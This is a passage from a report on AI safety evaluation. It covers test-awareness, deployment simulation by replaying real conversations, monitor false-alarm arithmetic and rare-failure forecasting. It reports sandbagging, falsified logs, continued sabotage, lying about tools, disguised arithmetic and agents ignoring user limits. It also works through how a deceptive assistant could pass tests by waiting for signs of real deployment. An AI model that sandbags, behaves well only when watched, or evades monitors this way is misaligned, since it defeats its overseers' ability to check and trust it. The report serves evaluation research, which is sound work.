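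One reason for the disagreement may be that a model can take a request for different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request they take for a test of their capabilities. They may be less likely to comply with one they take for a safety test, and an average over both could show no effect even if both effects are large. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a test may even make behaviour worse, if a model treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

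For GPT-5.2 itself, the evidence is suggestive. Monitors rated how much the reasoning about oversight in each chain of thought had affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These averages include samples without any such reasoning, so much of the difference comes from how often it occurs. The ratings are also judgments about why the model acted, rather than experimental results.

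During a stretch of o3's training aimed only at capabilities, OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was aware of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't being trained on such tests. The model reasoned about oversight both when it behaved well and when it behaved badly. In one scenario that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of that stretch to 2.7% at release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

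This evidence seems enough to establish that some models behave differently in some tests when they recognise that they are being tested. It isn't enough to let evaluators correct a test result for this effect, because the size and even the direction of the effect vary. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said too often that it was aware of being tested. But AISI publishes its results on whether models sabotage safety research, with the caveat that models are increasingly aware of being tested. It found no unprompted sabotage, but when it started Claude Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage, the model actively continued in 7% of cases.

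### Doing badly on purpose

In capability tests, evaluators usually worry about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example from Claude 3.7. The model read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. If the evaluators had hidden the test better, the model might have scored lower, giving them a less accurate estimate of its ability.

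The scheming tests that o3 took include a similar scenario, in which a high score would block deployment. OpenAI found that the rate of misaligned actions in this scenario rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of o3's capability training to 10.8% in the released model. The model already knows that it is being evaluated, because the instructions mention it. OpenAI also tried a version in which a low score would block deployment. During capability training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly. So hiding the test would not fully solve the problem, because what the model has read about the consequences of its score also matters.

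Sandbagging is therefore another reason to treat a capability score as a minimum.

### Why a test can't copy the most dangerous situations

The features that gave GPT-5.2's tests away, such as file names and exam questions, are easy to remove. Limits on what the model can do are much harder to remove, because a test must be safe to fail and the situations that worry evaluators most are those in which the model could do serious harm. A sufficiently capable model could therefore look for signs that its actions have real effects, and treat them as evidence that it isn't in a test. AISI's July exercise did give agents real access, and real people had to deal with the consequences.

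The same difficulty affects attempts to measure a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers could build a mock test and a mock deployment and compare the model's behaviour in them, but both would have to be safe, so a clever model could correctly treat both as tests. Williams and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using real traffic, but that meant working with a model that was already public. Almost all of the traffic was ordinary chat, which offered little opportunity for catastrophe.

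Models can in principle tell a test from real use, but today's models don't necessarily do it well. For example, the Anthropic model that stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real usually continued the attack in the re-runs.

Tests can still be useful if a model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model notices 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it doesn't notice one. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see about 10 failures. Tests are less likely to reveal rarer misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in only 1% of the situations it takes to be real, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 tests is about 10%, compared with almost 100% if it never recognised tests.

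Kovařík and colleagues consider a more calculating system. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no failures, uses it for 10,000 jobs. The assistant "wants" to insert security flaws once it is in use, and places no value on anything else. If it can't distinguish tests from jobs at all, it has to choose one probability p of inserting a flaw, and it does best by maximising

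(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000.

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing every test, and the rest is the number of flaws it can expect to insert afterwards. Its best choice is p = 1/1001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws. The tests will probably catch it, and the risk of being caught also makes it behave well in 99.9% of jobs.

This result depends on the assistant never being sure that a job is real. Suppose instead that 1% of the real jobs contain something that could not appear in a test, such as details too rich for anyone to have invented. An assistant that behaves perfectly until it sees such a sign will pass all 1,000 tests, or a million, and then insert about 100 flaws. It can do this without ever recognising a test, so deployment awareness, the recognition that a situation is real, may matter more than evaluation awareness.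 If unmistakable signs appear only in tests, the assistant's best opportunity is a job with no signs either way. Some tests will also have no such signs, so running more tests can help to catch it.

Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which people planned for a product to behave differently after testing. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update, which was programmed to take effect only months later. A reviewer testing a new printer could not have seen the change. An AI system could show the same pattern if it had a hidden aim and enough foresight to wait, or if its training happened to produce the pattern without planning.

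There is little sign of this in current models. OpenAI manually confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT answers in one sample and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations in another. The model did not show awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. Models may already be able to recognise real use, though. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified almost 95% of real conversations as real, and it misclassified as real at most about 1% of the trajectories in any group of conventional tests. AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real deployment more closely, which should lead models to mistake tests for real use more often. The tool would not help in situations where the model can tell from its access or the stakes that it is in real use.

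## Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations people have already had with an older model. Because real users wrote the inputs, they contain few of the clues that reveal a purpose-written test, and GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The developer counts how often the new model misbehaves, uses the result to forecast its behaviour after release, and later checks the forecast.

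### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, break it into five steps. Call the unreleased model X and the older one Y.

1. Sample conversations at random from Y's recent traffic. Keep each one up to a message from the user, and delete everything after it.
2. Have X write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
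4. Fix a grader for each kind (here, a model with written instructions) and count the replies that it flags.
5. If X is released, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results.

The share of replies that a grader flags in step 4 is the predicted rate of that behaviour, written r(X → Y) because X is replying to conversations from Y. The share it flags in step 5 is the realised rate, r(X). If r1 is the predicted rate and r2 the realised one, the error of the forecast is

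max(r1/r2, r2/r1).

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a forecast of 15 has an error of 15/10 = 1.5, and so does a forecast of 6.67, since 10/6.67 = 1.5. Williams and colleagues call the measure symmetric because forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor get the same error.

A ratio makes sense because some behaviours are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the realised rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 answers. A forecast error of 5 per 100,000 would be small for the most common behaviour but more than twice the realised rate of the rarest. Ratios don't work when a count is zero, so the researchers calculate the rate for K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1). No cases in 200,000 answers then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

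Once the system is set up, replaying conversations takes much less manual work than conventional testing, in which evaluators normally have to write or collect prompts for each danger they have thought of. With replay, they can use one sample of conversations to check for every behaviour on the list.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These involved the versions of four successive models that reason before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a job that the model hadn't done.

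Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April, after it. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. They therefore accurately call these forecasts "outcome-blinded", but the forecasts are weaker evidence than ones made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the method with. Both corrections made the method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect the team of picking flattering numbers.

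The replays did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold in harmful content, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These cases come from all three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its unsafe share stayed at 0%. The replays' one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which they predicted would become less common but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

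OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 for forecasts of the rates themselves, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster who knew only which behaviours are common would also get a high correlation, because some are a hundred times more common than others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and about 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

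That assumption was hard to improve on. The table compares it with the replays for six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 real rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
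| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The replays' clearest success was in forecasting lying about tools, where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. This behaviour became three times as common, and the forecast was almost exact. But across all 20 behaviours, the replays did no better on average than assuming no change. The researchers had registered a prediction that the replays would do better, and they report that the data did not support it. The score they used measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. Common behaviours dominate this score, so the poor forecast for fabricated facts made it much worse.

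The replays had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 behaves much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that the simulation has a fixed bias that is most noticeable when the true rate hardly changes. This seems right, but it doesn't help much before a release, when nobody knows which behaviours will change that much. A developer who sees a forecast of a large rise has to decide whether it is real or an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make this difficult.

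To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so any gap between that replay and the real rate must come from the simulated environment or chance. They then compared this replay with one of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, to isolate the effect of people having different conversations with a new model. They traced most of the largest errors to the environment, which is fairly good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, and say they have since corrected it.

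### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, had the worst forecast, but it is also the best argument for replaying real conversations. The model did arithmetic in its web browser and presented it as a search, so a user might have thought that the answer came from a source. The harm in any one conversation is probably small, but the developers had not intended this form of deception, and no one had a test for it.

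A replay could have found calculator hacking because ordinary requests were enough to bring it out. GPT-5.1 would do it when given the kinds of request people had been sending to GPT-5, even if the old conversation contained no example of it. The audit in step 3 looks for odd patterns, including ones nobody has named in advance. Williams and colleagues tried this after the fact and concluded that their audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed the behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the four models.

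The researchers are careful not to claim too much from one success in hindsight with a relatively common behaviour. Their registered prediction that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003% has a similar weakness. The audit of real traffic found none, but this confirms the prediction only if the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample of roughly 700,000. The main evidence that it does comes from calculator hacking, which was far more common.

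Discovering a behaviour is also easier than measuring it. A developer who relied on the GPT-5.4 forecast would have thought calculator hacking was nearly solved, but it more than tripled.

### Why agents are harder to replay

A developer can regenerate a chat reply without affecting anything else, because the reply is mostly text. An agent's work can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, databases and websites, and it may be impossible to rebuild their earlier state exactly. Giving the unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent, since the model could leak data or delete files.

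Williams and colleagues get round this by using a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given. They tried it on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, using GPT-5.4 as the simulator and GPT-5.5 as the new agent.

Without help, the simulator was unconvincing. The researchers showed a judge model the same opening followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator four aids:

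- the original trajectory, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the new agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed nothing from outside;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services, so that it could look things up without changing them.

With all four aids, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped by itself, and the gains seemed to add up.

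The original trajectory is especially useful for reproducing failures, such as a service that was briefly down. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulation in which everything works may make the agent look better behaved than it is. Such surprises may also explain a small oddity in the chat results, where mentions of being tested were less common in replays than in real use. A reply in an online discussion of the paper attributes this to tool errors and unexpected file changes, which make a model suspect a test even in real use.

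The 49.5% does not prove that the simulation is faithful. The judge was a model, and the researchers adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool it, although they strengthened the judge in between. The original trajectory also helps least when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, which is when an evaluator most wants to know what happens next. A better check is to compare the rates of misalignment in replays with the real rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were close, or in OpenAI's words "just about, within error bars". This check doesn't include a change of model, though, and a forecast is meant to predict the effect of such a change.

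OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), replays of internal coding work showed slightly more misalignment than with GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it of low severity. Level 3 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4 occurred in 0.01% of replays for both models, and level 4 never occurred. Human reviewers sorted most of the flagged cases into recurring patterns. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore the user's limits on code changes, and to start acting when the user had only asked a question. Lim and Neo had built a scenario to test for the last of these behaviours, while OpenAI found it in replays of real employees' requests.

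### Public conversations as a substitute

Only developers have their users' recent conversations, so outside evaluators can't repeat these studies directly. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats without identifying details.

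Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for chats that are two or three years old and were held with much weaker models.

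The errors vary widely around the averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most related to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, than for the rest. The chats are short. About 67% of the sample have two or fewer user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Calculator hacking is one of the six categories, yet GPT-5.1 did it on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to the real one. Old chats can evidently reveal some tool-related failures, but not reliably.

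Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, hiding the chain of thought from the graders raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Anyone can use public data to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model look for anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that AISI adapted for its tests of Astra, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.973). The match is surprising because Petri is designed to find serious misbehaviour, such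 as deception and resisting oversight, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Ordinary failures may predict serious ones, but Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less encouraging explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

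### What a replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic through the API, the interface other companies use to build products on the models. Coding agents appear only in the separate study of employees' sessions. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat, so the missing traffic may well differ from the rest in important ways.

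Each replay also covers only one turn. The older model wrote all the earlier answers, and the user never responds to the new model's answer, so the sample leaves out conversations that only the new model would have led astray. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That may be true for chat, but it seems unlikely for an agent that works for hours, where harm can build up through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI itself argues, in discussing models built for very long tasks, that an evaluation should match the length of real trajectories.

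Errors by the graders are harder to notice, because the same graders produce both the predicted and the realised rate. A grader that misses half of all harassment cases will tend to do so both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. These errors don't always cancel, however. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations led its graders to report made-up facts where there were none, possibly more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

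New kinds of misbehaviour are a particular problem for graders. To simulate one, OpenAI removed a known category from the instructions of the monitor that grades its coding agents. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. People mainly review cases rated at levels 3 and 4, so they might have missed most of these cases. Many graders also depend on the chain of thought, so they would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

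Replays can't measure very rare behaviours. In OpenAI's experiments the limit was about one case in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues propose choosing conversations that are more likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for that bias. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. Neither approach works if the sample contains no conversation that would provoke the failure. Adversarial tests are still necessary for such cases, and OpenAI presents replays as an addition to them.

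Failures are hardest to forecast when they depend on uses that don't exist yet. People ask a model for things they think it can do, so past conversations reflect what people thought earlier models could do. This caused only modest errors in the study because its four models were similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if what a model can do or access changed suddenly. For example, ChatGPT logs from 2025 would have been little help in predicting how an agent behaves after 19 hours of trying to break into a server.

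## The arithmetic of rare events

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The calculation is short and applies to any test. If a behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it doesn't occur in one run is 1 − p, and the chance that it doesn't occur in any of n runs is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

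1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in a test of 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 runs and 95% in 3,000. More than a third of 1,000-run tests would therefore miss it.

### What a clean test rules out

Evaluators usually need to reason in the other direction. They have seen no failures and want to know how high the true rate could still be. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

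(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical product with 10 million uses.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
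|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

So 3,000 clean runs, a large test for an agent that works for hours, are compatible with 10,000 failures in deployment. They are also compatible with none, because the bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

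The bound also assumes that the evaluators would notice any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a trial reports no harm. If a judge model detects only half of all failures in an AI test, the bound doubles, and 3,000 runs with no detected failures are consistent with up to 20,000 failures in 10 million uses.

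Another assumption is that the runs are independent draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three fairly small models school arithmetic problems, varying the names and numbers. The failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. When failures are concentrated like this, the number of different prompts matters as well as the number of runs. Suppose that 1% of prompts always cause a failure. A test of 3,000 different prompts will almost certainly include at least one of them. A test of 30 prompts, run 100 times each, also has 3,000 runs, but there is a 74% chance that it includes none.

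Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more runs than seeing it once. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. Searching for several unknown behaviours at once also takes more runs than the rule of three suggests. Williams and colleagues audited roughly 700,000 ChatGPT answers, for which the rule gives a bound of 0.43 per 100,000. But they needed at least 10 cases of a new behaviour to be sure of noticing it, and they allowed for up to 10 new behaviours. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases in the answers they audited.

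### When almost every alarm is false

A monitor in deployment has the advantage of scale, since it can read all 10 million uses and not just a few thousand. But it also has 10 million chances to raise a false alarm. Its precision depends on the prevalence of the behaviour as well as on the monitor itself:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

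In another invented example, 100 of 10 million trajectories are bad. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 90 of the bad trajectories. It also flags about 10,000 of the others, which means fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real.

The same monitor would look excellent in a typical test, where developers might give it 100 bad and 100 good trajectories.

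| | Balanced test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories | 100 | 100 |
| Good trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Real alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 0.1 on average | About 10,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The monitor has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, and only the number of good trajectories differs. At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about 21 working weeks to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

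A balanced test set of this size can't even establish that the false positive rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the 100 good trajectories would most likely produce no false alarms, which by the rule of three only shows that the rate is probably below 3%. At 3%, the monitor would raise 300,000 false alarms in live traffic. Developers therefore need to test a monitor on a great many harmless examples.

GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 0.3% of its answers. For a behaviour that common, the same monitor would have a precision of about 74%. Excessive false alarms are mainly a problem for rare behaviours, which include most of the catastrophic ones.

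### Adding a second filter

Developers can pass the alarms to a second filter before people see them, as Anthropic did when it searched its internal transcripts. The second filter reads far fewer trajectories than the first, so it can be slower and more expensive per trajectory.

Suppose the second filter also has a recall of 90%, and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the roughly 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers now have about 181 cases to read, 45% of them real, instead of more than 10,000. But the second filter misses 9 real cases that the first one caught. Together the two filters have a recall of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so 19 of the 100 bad trajectories never reach a reviewer.

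Multiplying the rates like this is valid only if the filters err independently, so the second filter must be no more likely to flag a harmless trajectory that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless trajectory. This is often doubtful. If both filters are language models reading the same transcript, both may mistake an authorised security exercise for an attack. The second filter might then wrongly keep, for example, half of the first one's false alarms.

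| | First filter only | Second filter, independent errors | Second filter, shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases left | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| False alarms left | About 10,000 | About 100 | About 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% | 1.6% |

Testing the second filter on randomly chosen harmless traffic would hardly reveal the problem, because the 5,000 shared false alarms make up only 0.05% of that traffic. The filter could still have an overall false positive rate of 1%. To find out how well it will work, developers have to test it on trajectories that the first filter has flagged. They can also make shared errors less likely by giving the second filter different information, such as a record of what the user was authorised to do.

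Shared misses have the opposite effect. If the second filter would miss only the 10 bad trajectories that the first missed, it loses none of the remaining 90. Independent errors therefore help the second filter remove false alarms but also make it miss some real cases. Developers who care most about recall can run both filters on all the traffic and review whatever either one flags. With independent errors, this would catch 99 of the 100 bad trajectories but produce about 110,000 false alarms.

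### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

Before a release there is no live traffic to monitor, and 30 million test runs are seldom practical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure.

A model that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour being tested for.

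1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, which is approximately a straight line on this scale.

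Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have roughly a 2% chance of causing the failure, although nobody has tested a prompt anywhere near that bad.

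Researchers can use the same line to forecast how many prompts will exceed a given level of danger, or the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now several generations old. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. For the worst prompt, over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. A factor of 10 is a wide margin, but a developer who knew only that the test was clean would know much less. The forecasts were too low 34%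 of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, because calculating this takes little compute. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, but they required at least 100 answers for each prompt.

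### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/1,000 of a case. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of containing a single case.

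Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extend the idea to events as rare as 1 in a billion. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the event more often, without needing examples of it. They have so far tested this only on two small models and on artificial events whose true probability they could check independently. For the rarest events on the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, because the samples will then contain few or no failures of that kind.

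Both methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts lead to a long answer, 10% of those to a very long one, and 10% of those to an extremely long one, then an extremely long answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each step is easy to measure. The researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say that the results do not estimate how often this happens in deployment.

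### When the line breaks

Every forecast of this kind assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. The highest test scores would come only from ordinary prompts, so a line drawn through them would not predict the model's behaviour on the rare ones.

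Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. This is worrying because Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that random variation in the top scores tends to push the forecast up, while a rare kind of prompt, or a tail that curves away from the line, can push it down by much more.

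One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. The idea seems promising, but the training presumably has to include the rare kinds of prompt that matter, so it would not help much with uses nobody has thought of.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but under easier conditions. They collected 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used a random 30% of them to forecast the risk from the other 70%. This supports using the method to forecast risk from more traffic of the same kind, but it involves very little extrapolation. Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, by up to three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, but going from 1,000 test prompts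 to 10 million uses would mean extrapolating by four orders of magnitude.

The way people use a model can change for innocent reasons, such as a new tool that leads them to send new kinds of request, or because someone is searching for a failure. The forecasts treat each prompt as a random draw, but an attacker can keep the prompts that almost work and vary them. Even a small search can be effective. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the most harmful rewording. An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly. In the invented example above, the worst of 100,000 prompts had a 2% chance of success each time it was sent. Someone who finds that prompt and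 sends it 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

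## What gets recorded and who can read it

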